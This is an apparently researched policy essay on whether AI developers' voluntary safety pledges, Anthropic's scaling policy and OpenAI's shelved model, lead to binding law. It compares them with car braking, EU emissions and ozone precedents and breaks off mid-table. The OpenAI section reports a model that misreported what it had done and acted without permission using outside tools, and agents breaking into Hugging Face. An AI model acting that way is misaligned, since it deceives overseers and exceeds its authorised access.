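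In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The group cited the February decision among other complaints and, according to its newsletter, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, so they can't all have been objecting to the dropped commitment to pause. The statement shows that a visible reversal can still attract criticism nine months later, but not that the reversal did Anthropic much commercial harm.

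Parts of the original policy lasted. Anthropic had defined its third level of safeguards in detail, applied it to its models in May 2025 and was still promising in 2026 to maintain or improve it. Anthropic said the policy had pushed its staff to build better filters for dangerous content, and found the cost reasonable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that later versions also kept procedural commitments such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to see that the company follows the policy. That role still exists, which fits the research on diversity staff. But the officer could not be relied on to protect the pause, because under the new policy the officer and the chief executive propose changes and the board approves them.

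### OpenAI's shelved model

When OpenAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, it too promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below set thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* barred it from releasing a model with highly dangerous capabilities until it had sufficiently reduced the risks, and required safeguards during development for the most dangerous models. An internal advisory group recommended safeguards, but the company's leaders could reject its advice. In 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

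In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed down anyway. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early tests suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the most dangerous level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave both as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring added about 20% to OpenAI's computing costs.

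On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. The model was better than its predecessors at long tasks, but it was less honest than the one before it about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

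It is less clear which commitment OpenAI was keeping. The danger levels in its framework concern a model's capabilities, while GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests of its behavior. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, argued that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing the most advanced training, but the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The standard that stopped the release therefore seems to have been largely internal, and the decision is better evidence that OpenAI's safety staff had influence than that a public pledge bound the company.

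Self-interest could also explain much of the decision. A model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a defective product as well as a safety risk. After the Hugging Face break-in, another incident would have been especially damaging. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI was also under pressure from former researchers' warnings and employees' resignations, and that it was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

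OpenAI did give something up by shelving the model. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI confirmed the decision, a contrast 吕 (2026) also drew in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, a report from the Chinese outlet Yicai. But OpenAI could go on selling its existing models, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision delayed OpenAI by weeks, while a company that paused training indefinitely could lose its place among the leaders.

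### What separates the commitments that held

The two companies supply three commitments to compare, because Anthropic kept one part of its policy and dropped another.

| | Anthropic's third-level safeguards | Anthropic's promise to pause | OpenAI's standard for GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggered it | Tests that Anthropic found ambiguous, so it acted as a precaution | The same kind of tests, with the higher levels largely undefined | A worse result than the previous model's |
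| Cost of keeping it | Reasonable, according to Anthropic | Possibly a long halt with no fixed end | One launch, with a successor weeks away |
| Dependence on rivals | Worked whatever rivals did | Might achieve little if rivals carried on | Worked whatever rivals did |
| Result | In force since May 2025 | Dropped in February 2026, before use | Release cancelled in September 2026 |

The most obvious difference is cost. Anthropic could afford the two commitments that held, but the commitment to pause, which gave way, could have threatened its business. Pausing was also harder to accept because its benefit depended on rivals. If they had carried on, Anthropic might have lost ground without making the world any safer. A filter for questions about weapons, by contrast, protects people from Anthropic's own model even if another company has no filter.

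Specific wording seems to help when it describes both the trigger and the response. Anthropic's promise specified a pause but not exactly when the higher levels would require it. An advocate could ask for a named test, a threshold and a list of measures that follow. Even then, the test may measure danger poorly. Anthropic found that passing its biology tests did not show that a model would help anyone make a weapon.

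Outside checking doesn't explain the difference between these cases, because no outsider could block any of the decisions. OpenAI cancelled its release after internal tests, so a company can hold to a standard without an outside check. But outsiders can't tell whether it released other models with similar results. Anthropic's new policy gives outside reviewers a larger role by requiring them to examine a risk report if the model is capable enough and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the trust that helps oversee Anthropic has also had the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The reviewers can publish their criticism but can't stop a release.

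The law may not cover the voluntary parts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. Anthropic uses a separate compliance framework to meet the requirements of laws such as SB 53. OpenAI also has a separate governance framework for its legal duties, and its Preparedness Framework contains practices that go beyond them. An advocate who wins a new promise should check which document it goes into, because a promise outside the one covering legal duties is probably easier to withdraw.

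Both companies have since argued for rules that would bind their rivals too. Anthropic wrote that third parties should ultimately decide whether each developer's safety arguments are good enough. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared international standards the week before the shelving. In December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarised the company's argument that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to competitors. Both companies may be sincere, but this position also lets a company support a strict rule without having to follow it until everyone else agrees.

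Two companies' decisions are very little evidence. They became news because one was a reversal and the other was rare, so they don't show how often companies keep ordinary commitments. The cases also differ in almost every way. OpenAI acted after a serious security incident, while Anthropic revised its policy before the summer's wave of reports about misbehaving agents and might have decided differently in September. A better test would follow many commitments from the day companies made them, including those that nobody wrote about.

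Anthropic cited competition, politics and unreliable tests, and OpenAI cited the model's behaviour. Neither blamed advocates for asking too often, but that proves little, because companies are unlikely to admit they are tired of safety requests. Still, the reasons they gave fit the interests account better than the idea that earlier requests had used up their goodwill.

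## Do voluntary pledges bring binding rules closer or hold them off?

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want rules that would bind their rivals too, but legislators may see less need for such rules once the companies have made voluntary commitments. **Forestalling** happens when a voluntary commitment weakens or delays a binding rule. Economists often call this preemption, which is different from the federal preemption of state laws. The opposite hope is for **codification**, in which a legislature or regulator turns the content of a voluntary commitment into a binding rule. The same pledge can lead to both, because a law can copy what companies promised and omit everything else.

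### How a pledge can make a law not worth a campaign

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how a firm could forestall a pollution law by cleaning up voluntarily. In their model, citizens get a law only if they organise and lobby for it, which takes time and money. The firm first decides how much to clean up. Citizens then campaign only if a law would bring enough further benefit to justify the effort, so the firm's best choice may be to clean up just enough to make a campaign not worthwhile.

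Suppose a law would cut pollution by 60 tonnes, and each tonne cut is worth $1 million to the public. A campaign costs $20 million and always succeeds. Cleaning up costs the firm $0.5 million a tonne.

| What happens | Pollution cut | Public's gain, less campaign costs | Firm's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge, so the public campaigns for a law | 60 tonnes | $40 million | $30 million |
| Pledge of 30 tonnes, but the public still campaigns | 60 tonnes | $40 million | $30 million |
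| Pledge of 40 tonnes, so nobody campaigns | 40 tonnes | $40 million | $20 million |

If the firm pledges to cut 30 tonnes, a law would still add $30 million of benefit, more than the $20 million cost of campaigning for it. If the firm pledges 40, the law would add only $20 million, so the public would gain nothing by campaigning. The firm then saves $10 million compared with the law and emits 20 tonnes more. The public is no worse off, because it saves the cost of the campaign. The public comes out ahead if the firm overestimates the threat. A firm that thought a campaign would cost only $10 million would pledge 50 tonnes, and the public would be $10 million better off than with the law.

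The firm's pledge depends on the threat of regulation. If a campaign cost more than $60 million, nobody would start one and the firm would promise nothing. Maxwell and his colleagues found some support for this in records of toxic chemical releases. Firms reduced their releases more when the threat of regulation, measured by membership in conservation groups, grew. Advocates who make campaigning cheaper can therefore get a larger pledge even if no law passes.

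Thomas Lyon, one of the three, argued in the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003) that this kind of self-regulation is unlikely to harm the public. If the industry does too little, activists can still campaign with the resources they saved the first time.

That reassurance fails if the firm doesn't keep its word. If it promises to cut 40 tonnes and cuts 10, the public has given up a gain of $40 million for one of $10 million. Activists may also find it harder to campaign later than it would have been at the time of the pledge. Campaigning costs little while the public is paying attention after an accident, and a firm can sign a pledge then and withdraw it later. If a campaign would cost $70 million by that point, the public gets nothing.

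The people who pay for the campaign may also get only part of the benefit. If members of the campaign group receive half of it, a law is worth $30 million to them, and a pledge of 20 tonnes is enough to make them stop campaigning. The public as a whole then gains $20 million instead of $40 million. AI safety groups are in roughly this position because they pay for campaigns that would protect everybody.

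In Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad's model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but delays regulation. Delay could be especially harmful for the most severe AI risks, because a law to prevent a catastrophe is useless if it arrives afterwards, whereas activists can campaign again after a firm has polluted a river for another five years. In the model, activists benefit from self-regulation when no regulator is active, because firms do it to avoid or end boycotts, but end up worse off when one is active, because firms do it to head off the regulator. An advocate facing a legislature that will not act therefore has more reason to ask for a pledge than one who is close to getting a law.

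Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argued that voluntary agreements organised by governments may be weak tools that officials use when opposition has already made a tax infeasible. If so, the presence of many pledges and no law in a country would not be evidence that the pledges had blocked legislation. But Lyon also warned that companies have more reason to spend money defeating a bill if they expect a friendly voluntary programme to follow its failure.

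### Do pledges reduce support for a law?

The model assumes that people who want a law will want it less once companies have done something. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018) on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that demand environmental rules. The bird conservation society Audubon helped them reach the activists. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

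Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, doubted that real pledges have much effect on the public. They ran two preregistered experiments with more than 2,800 people, chosen to resemble the American population. In one, reading about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste made no significant difference to participants' support for a law requiring deposits on bottles. Those who read about them thought better of the company, but were no more persuaded when it took a position for or against the law.

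For the other experiment, Kim and colleagues chose conditions in which a pledge should have the most influence. The topic was neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, on which few people have firm opinions. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to reduce their use, with an endorsement from Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100. Participants who had read about Walmart were more likely to think the problem was already being fixed, a belief associated with less support for a law. They also expected Walmart to resist regulation less, which was associated with more support. These two effects largely cancelled out.

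Kim and colleagues also repeated the test in which Malhotra and colleagues had found that industry-wide action lowered support. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who had clearly taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, which could have been chance. The forestalling effect is therefore probably small among ordinary voters. But the replication did not include activists or officials, who matter more in the economic model because they decide whether to campaign and whether to write a bill.

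Several researchers have studied a related question, whether people who have taken action themselves want less from government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan encouraged households to save electricity. Seth Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people there and gave half of them a checklist of energy-saving actions to tick. Those given the checklist were about 13% less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, according to Kubota (2017), in *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts*. Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it. The more boxes they ticked, the more their opposition to government action grew. A checklist with one very easy action had no effect.

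Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports a similar result among 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Reading about the importance of individual action lowered their support for climate policy in agriculture. However, *Moderating spillover* found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduced support for policy, and that one condition for any reduction was that the policy's costs appeared to fall on individuals instead of industry. Unlike Werfel's carbon tax, a law requiring AI developers to hire auditors would not visibly raise people's own bills, so it should be less vulnerable to this effect.

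The most realistic test took place shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law. In *Green Investing and Political Behavior*, Kölbel, Ramelli and colleagues (2023) offered some of 2,051 people the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund. The offer reduced neither their donations to the campaign for the law nor their intention to vote for it. The published version (2026) adds a British replication with similar results and concludes that green investing may slightly increase support. However, buying into a fund is a private act and gives the investor little information about whether the industry has solved the problem.

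David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found much larger effects in six experiments reported in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019). They asked people to decide whether to introduce a carbon tax, and offered some of them a painless alternative. The alternative was a nudge (a measure that steers people without forcing them) that would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. These participants could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither.

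| Participants and situation | Supported the tax when it came alone or first | Supported the tax when the nudge came with it or first |
|---|---|---|
| General public, 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| General public, costs of the tax emphasised | 45% | 26% |
| The same, with a nudge about pensions instead | 44% | 44% |
| Alumni of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| General public, final experiment | 70% | 60% |
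| The same, told that the nudge would achieve little | | 72% |
| The same, told that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes | | 73% |

The pension nudge didn't reduce support for the tax, so people weren't just reluctant to adopt two policies at once. They seem to have hoped that the easy measure would spare them the hard one. More than half of the alumni had held a job in which they influenced public policy, so expertise did little to prevent the effect. But telling people how little the nudge would achieve, or making the tax look less costly, removed the effect without reducing support for the nudge.

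Unlike Walmart's audience, these participants had the soft measure as an alternative while deciding on the hard one. Kim and colleagues described something a company was already doing. A pledge may therefore be most likely to forestall a law when an industry offers it during debate over a bill. Advocates who welcome the pledge at that point would do well to say exactly how little it covers, what the law would add, and at what cost.

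*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, found that people on average preferred government to private authority over AI, and safety to innovation. Respondents in Brazil slightly favoured self-regulation by technology firms, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Participants did not read about a company's safety pledge before answering, so the experiment shows how much support for government authority a pledge would have to overcome, but not whether it could.

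### How a pledge can prepare for a law

Legislators seldom know what a safety measure would cost, and the companies that would pay for it have a reason to exaggerate. A company that adopts the measure voluntarily exposes the exaggeration. Lyon gives the example of the chemical maker DuPont, whose 1988 offer to stop producing ozone-destroying gases showed regulators that substitutes were feasible. DuPont was ahead in making those substitutes, so it also profited when the rules tightened.

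Lyon distinguished between an industry acting together to fend off rules and a single firm seeking an advantage over its competitors. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues support this distinction, since pledges by a whole industry reduced demand for regulation the most. This is awkward for AI safety advocates, who usually prefer a pledge signed by every leading developer to a pledge by one. The joint pledge may well do more for safety in the short run. But if one developer accepts outside audits and its rivals refuse, a legislator can see that audits are possible and that some developers won't accept them unless forced.

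A company that has already paid for a measure also has a reason to want others bound. By the time of Lyon's article, the aluminium producer Alcoa had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5% from their 1990 level and decided to testify for mandatory climate legislation. It wanted the law to credit past cuts when allocating emission permits. Lyon thought promising companies this credit could build support for a law, because the credit has value only if the law passes. A safety pledge could work the same way if a government promised early signatories less paperwork under a later law.

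The risk is that the companies that act first also shape the rule. Lyon warned that a regulator who mainly cares about a domestic firm might use that firm's example to justify standards that shut out competitors and do little for the environment. In AI, a large developer could support a licensing rule that it already meets and a smaller rival can't afford to meet, whether or not the rule makes models safer.

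Pledges also give legislators terms they can use and give officials practice. This doesn't make legislators act, but it shortens the work once they decide to. Developers' safety frameworks made it common to talk about capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. By 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, could compare the published policies of a dozen companies under shared headings. The British testers described earlier learned to examine unreleased models while access was voluntary, and a regulator with legal powers would need the same skills.

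### Voluntary to join, costly to break

Most arguments about pledges assume that breaking one has no legal consequence. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), by The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts and colleagues, models a different arrangement. Developers choose whether to join a safety agreement, but those who join and then break it are sanctioned by other developers or by an institution.

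The model starts with two developers racing for a large prize. Each can take precautions or skip them to move faster, at the risk of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Suppose a reckless developer is 1.5 times as fast and has a 50% chance of disaster, and the prize counts as 100 at normal speed. This example leaves out the price of precautions and any income along the way. If both developers are careful, each can expect 50. If both are reckless, each can expect 50 × 1.5 × 0.5, or 37.5. If only one is reckless, it wins the race and can expect 100 × 1.5 × 0.5, or 75, while the careful one gets nothing.

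Each developer therefore does better by being reckless, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were careful. Developers in the model copy whoever is doing well. At this speed, recklessness spreads whenever the risk of disaster is below about 78%, but careful developers do better as a group whenever the risk is above about 33%. In general, the dilemma arises when the risk is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), where *s* is the reckless developer's speed relative to the careful one's.

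With the numbers above, a penalty of more than 25 for breaking the agreement would reduce the reckless developer's 75 to less than the 50 it would get if both developers kept their word. When the risk is below 33%, both developers do better by going fast, and they can stay out of the agreement to do so. A penalty on every developer that skips precautions would slow them down even then, which Han and his colleagues regard as over-regulation. They found that voluntary commitments with sanctions led to good outcomes in all the short races they studied.

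"Good" here means good for the developers. In the model, a disaster wipes out the reckless developer's own winnings and harms nobody else. If a disaster also harmed the public, precautions would be worthwhile at much lower risks, and a developer's freedom to stay out would look less attractive. The model also depends on somebody who can detect and punish a breach, which the White House accord lacks. The model has no legislature that might lose interest in a law after seeing the agreement, so it can't settle whether pledges hold off binding rules. It does support asking for a penalty along with the promise. California's SB 53 attaches penalties to developers' own frameworks, though publishing a framework is compulsory.

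### The 2023 argument over responsible scaling

In the autumn of 2023, people who broadly agreed about the dangers of AI argued over whether pledges would lead to law. Anthropic had just published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause if safeguards fell behind, and the team that later became METR was promoting the idea to other developers. Some advocates instead wanted an immediate pause on frontier development, which would be a binding rule if a government imposed it.

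Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that responsible scaling policies were a pause with written conditions, including conditions for resuming development, which a bare demand to stop lacks. He hoped governments would then make good policies mandatory, and thought it would be easier to persuade them to require something leading developers had already accepted.

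Paul Christiano, whose research centre had housed the METR team, was more guarded in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought even very good scaling policies would leave a large risk, and that a well-enforced global pause would reduce it further if the world could agree on one. He supported the policies partly because he expected them to make effective regulation more likely, a prediction that others could later check. He said he would have significant reservations if he thought they made it harder.

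Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy and married to Anthropic's president, took a similar position in *We're Not Ready*. He would have preferred much slower AI development, but thought scaling policies could win over people who did not yet believe AI was dangerous. They may refuse to stop today but agree to stop if a model proves able to help build a biological weapon. On this view, conditional promises build support for a rule that nobody could pass yet.

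Siméon Campos, who runs the French organisation SaferAI, replied with *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He pointed out that risk management in other industries begins by deciding how much risk is acceptable, which the scaling policies did not do. He also thought they understated the dangers and were vague enough for a company to promise a lot and deliver little. He expected them to do harm by default, and wanted law to build on established risk management instead. A legislator who believed the policies' account of the dangers would have less reason to act. Kim and colleagues had observed the same mechanism when readers thought Walmart was already fixing the problem.

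The two sides disagreed more about how governments would respond to the policies than about their content. Hubinger and Christiano imagined an official who sees the policy and asks why it isn't compulsory, while Campos imagined one who sees it and moves on to something else. Both kinds of official probably exist, and the experiments suggest that the same person can have both reactions.

Supporters of voluntary pledges were right to predict that parts of them would become law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a year of Anthropic's, and by 2026 California had made publishing one a legal duty. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it counted such laws among the policy's successes.

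Campos also had a point. SB 53 leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable, which was the gap he had identified in the pledges. In 2025, SaferAI assessed several companies' risk management and rated none better than weak. The promise to pause, which Hubinger had thought the best part, did not become law in California, and Anthropic then dropped its unilateral version. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, defended the revision. Chris Painter of METR, which had promoted these policies as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks from AI, told *Time* that the revision was more evidence that society was unprepared for them.

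The record doesn't show that governments would have done more if the policies had never existed. To make their case, critics would have to identify a law that legislators were willing to pass in 2023 or 2024 but gave up because of the pledges. SB 1047 is the obvious candidate, but the legislature passed it months after the Seoul pledges, and Governor Newsom's stated objection was that it covered too few models, not that companies were already doing enough.

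### What would tell forestalling from codification

A law that repeats a pledge's wording is weaker evidence that pledges lead to binding rules than it seems, because the pledge may have kept the law from going further. Supporters of pledges can say that the companies' promises made the modest state laws in CSIS's comparison possible, and critics can say that the same promises made stricter laws look extreme. Both sides have to rule out a third explanation, that companies promise and legislatures require whatever is easy for companies to do, so neither causes the other.

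A more informative comparison would use two measures that impose similar burdens, only one of which companies had promised to adopt. If pledges tend to be codified, the promised measure should become law sooner than the other, whereas if they forestall legislation, it should take longer or come out weaker. Independent audits and checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power might make a usable pair, if researchers could agree on how burdensome each is. Researchers would also need to establish from earlier drafts and committee records what legislators intended before the pledge.

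How signatories respond to a bill that would make their own pledge compulsory is evidence of why they signed. Such a bill would add little to their costs and would bind their rivals, so a company that wanted a common rule should support it, while one that signed to avoid a law should oppose it or let its trade association do so. SB 53 came close to being such a bill, and the response was mixed. Anthropic supported it, while trade groups that represented some of the signatories asked for a veto.

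The forestalling model also predicts that companies will weaken their pledges when a law becomes less likely. Anthropic's 2026 revision, which the company blamed partly on the political climate, fits that prediction, but a company that had sincerely counted on governments to bind its rivals could have made the same revision. Forestalling would be the better explanation if companies restored their pledges as soon as a strict bill looked likely to pass and weakened them again once it failed.

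## Which other industries moved from small pledges to larger obligations?

AI developers' safety pledges are only a few years old, so it is too early to know what most of them will lead to. Carmakers, chemical firms and food companies made comparable promises ten to forty years ago, and some of these companies later faced much larger obligations.

Such histories are weak evidence about causes, because people are more likely to remember pledges that led to famous laws than pledges that led nowhere. The cases here therefore include a bill that never reached Congress, a programme that did not reduce pollution and a second pledge that many companies have failed to keep. For each outcome, the last column of the table gives the best explanation that does not depend on the first request.

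| Case | First request | Who agreed | How far they met it | Next request | Outcome | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking, US | Low-speed braking on nearly all new cars | 20 carmakers, 2016 | Fully, by 2026 | Braking at high speed and for pedestrians | Binding rule in 2024, with a delay to 2031 proposed | Congress ordered a rule |
| Carbon dioxide from cars, EU | Average of 140 g/km by 2008 or 2009 | European, Japanese and Korean carmakers, 1998–99 | About 70% of the promised cut by 2008 | 130 g/km, then 95 | Binding since 2009 | The EU's wider climate targets |
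| Ozone layer | Research and shared data | Governments, 1985 | Largely | Cuts, then phase-outs | Almost complete phase-out of the original chemicals | Alarming science and cheap substitutes |
| Cybersecurity, US | Use of a voluntary framework | No formal signatories | Unknown for most industries | Compulsory use by federal agencies | Binding on agencies since 2017 | The president could already give agencies orders |
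| Consumer privacy, US | Voluntary codes of conduct | Advertising groups, among others, 2012 | Hardly | A federal law | No sponsor in Congress | Privacy groups disliked the bill too |
| Responsible Care, US | Codes of environmental and safety practice | Members of the chemical trade association, 1988 | Pollution fell no faster than at other firms | Outside certification | Compulsory for members, but not by law | Dirtier firms were likelier to join |
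| Hens and chickens | Eggs from cage-free hens | Hundreds of food companies, mostly from 2015 | 89% of pledges due by 2023 | Slower-growing chickens with more space | Many signed, few delivered, some withdrew | The second request cost far more |

### Automatic braking in American cars

An automatic emergency braking system uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In September 2015, ten carmakers promised to install it. They made the promise to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund. In January 2016, three consumer groups petitioned NHTSA to make these systems compulsory. Two months later, before NHTSA had answered, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the American market pledged to make them standard on nearly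 all new cars.

The petitioners thought the pledge was meant to prevent the rule they wanted. The Center for Auto Safety (2016), one of the three groups, accused NHTSA of negotiating "behind closed doors" to avoid a rule. This was only partly fair, because half of the carmakers had committed before the petition, and NHTSA published minutes of the later meetings. But the pledge did help the agency refuse the petition in January 2017. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking* (2017) gave the pledge and NHTSA's own safety ratings among the reasons for the refusal. NHTSA expected them to bring much the same benefits as a rule, perhaps three years sooner. The insurers estimated that a three-year head start would prevent 28,000 crashes. The agency added that it could still write a rule later if necessary.

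The carmakers made a modest promise on automatic braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) explains that a system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. The carmakers kept the promise. About 90% of new light vehicles made in 2022 had automatic braking, and in December 2026 IIHS announced that the companies had met the last target, which covered heavier pickups and vans.

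By then NHTSA had written the binding rule after all. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) notes that the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur at speeds above 25 mph, which the pledge did not cover. The rule requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to brake for pedestrians, even in the dark. NHTSA expected it to save at least 362 lives a year.

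The pledge probably made this rule easier to justify. NHTSA argued that the technology was far more mature than in 2016, since many 2019 and 2020 models had repeatedly stopped in time at higher speeds than its existing tests required. Carmakers had gained experience with the technology by fitting it voluntarily. However, Congress had ordered NHTSA in 2021 to write a braking rule, so the agency had to produce one whether or not the pledge had gone well.

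The carmakers kept their first promise but still opposed the larger obligation. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued on 17 January 2025 and explained why in *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025). It supported automatic emergency braking (AEB) but considered the requirement to avoid all contact infeasible, and it cited the fulfilled pledge in its own favour. It also complained that NHTSA had rejected the industry's feedback "despite partnering with automakers on AEB in 2016". The carmakers evidently thought their earlier cooperation had earned them a more sympathetic hearing. Advocates who hope a first agreement will build goodwill should expect the other side to want something in return.

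The court put the lawsuit on hold in February 2025 while the Trump administration reviewed the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, saying that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The 2029 deadline stands until the agency completes the change. A safety group called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

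More than eight years passed between the consumer groups' petition and the car rule. The experience with heavy trucks suggests that the wait would have been long even without the carmakers' pledge, although trucks differ from cars in many ways. NHTSA granted a petition for a truck braking rule in 2015, had no comparable pledge from truck makers to rely on, and in 2017 ranked the truck rule above one for cars. Yet in June 2024, weeks after the car rule appeared, the Consumer Federation of America (2024) was still urging the government to finish the truck rule. The law firm Sidley found that car and truck regulators were planning a further braking proposal in their 2026 agenda.

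### European carmakers and carbon dioxide

A law also followed when European carmakers broke their promise. In 1998, their association committed to reduce the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars its members sold to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. Japanese and Korean carmakers made the same promise for 2009. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had made such commitments part of its strategy on car emissions, alongside consumer information and taxes. It warned that it would consider legislation if the industry failed.

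New cars emitted an average of 186 g/km of CO2 in 1995, according to Zemo Partnership's *European regulations for new car CO2 emissions enter into force*. The European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010) reports an average of 153.3 g/km for the European carmakers in 2008, so they had made roughly 70% of the promised cut.

European carmakers' average emissions fell by about 2 grams a year from 2000 to 2004, but they needed to cut almost 4 grams a year to reach the target. Over the next two years, the average fell by only 1 gram in total. In February 2007, the Commission announced that it would propose binding limits. The average fell by 2.7 grams that year and by 4.8 the next, the largest drop since monitoring began.

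Other factors besides the threat of a law helped push emissions down in 2008. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by Transport & Environment, a group that campaigns for cleaner vehicles, also credits record oil prices and new national taxes based on emissions. The financial crisis may have helped too, although the Commission found that the average new car was no less powerful than the year before and only slightly lighter. Still, carmakers made the least progress in the years when the pledge was their main obligation and a law seemed distant.

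The Commission concluded that Europe would miss its own goal of 120 g/km by 2012 without further measures. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set a limit of 130 g/km for the average new car, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and a limit of 95 g/km from 2020. Carmakers that exceeded their individual limits had to pay a penalty that grew with the excess. Transport & Environment believed the failed pledge inspired these targets. The EU had also just adopted a goal of cutting its total greenhouse gas emissions by at least 20% by 2020, which would have put pressure on carmakers even without the failed pledge.

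In 2000, the EU set up a system for collecting emissions data on every new car so that it could check the carmakers' progress on their pledge. The 2009 law built on that system and kept the pledge's approach of limiting the average across all cars sold. Regulators therefore did not have to argue with the industry over how to measure emissions while also arguing over how far to cut them.

The first binding EU limit on new cars' average CO2 emissions was 130 g/km, only 10 grams stricter than the carmakers' pledge, and it took full effect in 2015, seven years after the pledge fell due. The pledge seems to have delayed a law and then made it easier to write. New cars averaged less than the limit in official tests by 2013, two years early, although the International Council on Clean Transportation found a growing gap between test results and emissions on the road.

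Carmakers also met part of their promise by selling more diesel cars, which caused other harm. According to DieselNet's *EU*, a reference page on the carmakers' agreements, the pledges did much to encourage the shift to diesel, which rose from 31% of new cars in 2000 to 51% in 2008. Diesel cars emit less carbon dioxide per kilometre than similar petrol cars but more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. A pledge defined by one number gives companies a reason to improve that number even if doing so makes other things worse.

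Legislators can also loosen binding limits. EU law requires a 100% cut in new cars' CO2 emissions by 2035. *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that a European Parliament committee voted 48 to 30 in November 2026 to lower the target to 87.5%. The change is not yet law.

### The ozone treaties

The ozone treaties are the best example of a small agreement that grew. In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, agreeing to study the ozone layer, share data and cooperate, but not to cut anything. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were the main chemicals suspected of damaging the ozone layer, but some governments still doubted that the evidence justified limits.

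Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. They kept returning to it:

| Year | What governments added |
|---|---|
| 1990, London | A complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000, and a fund to help poorer countries comply |
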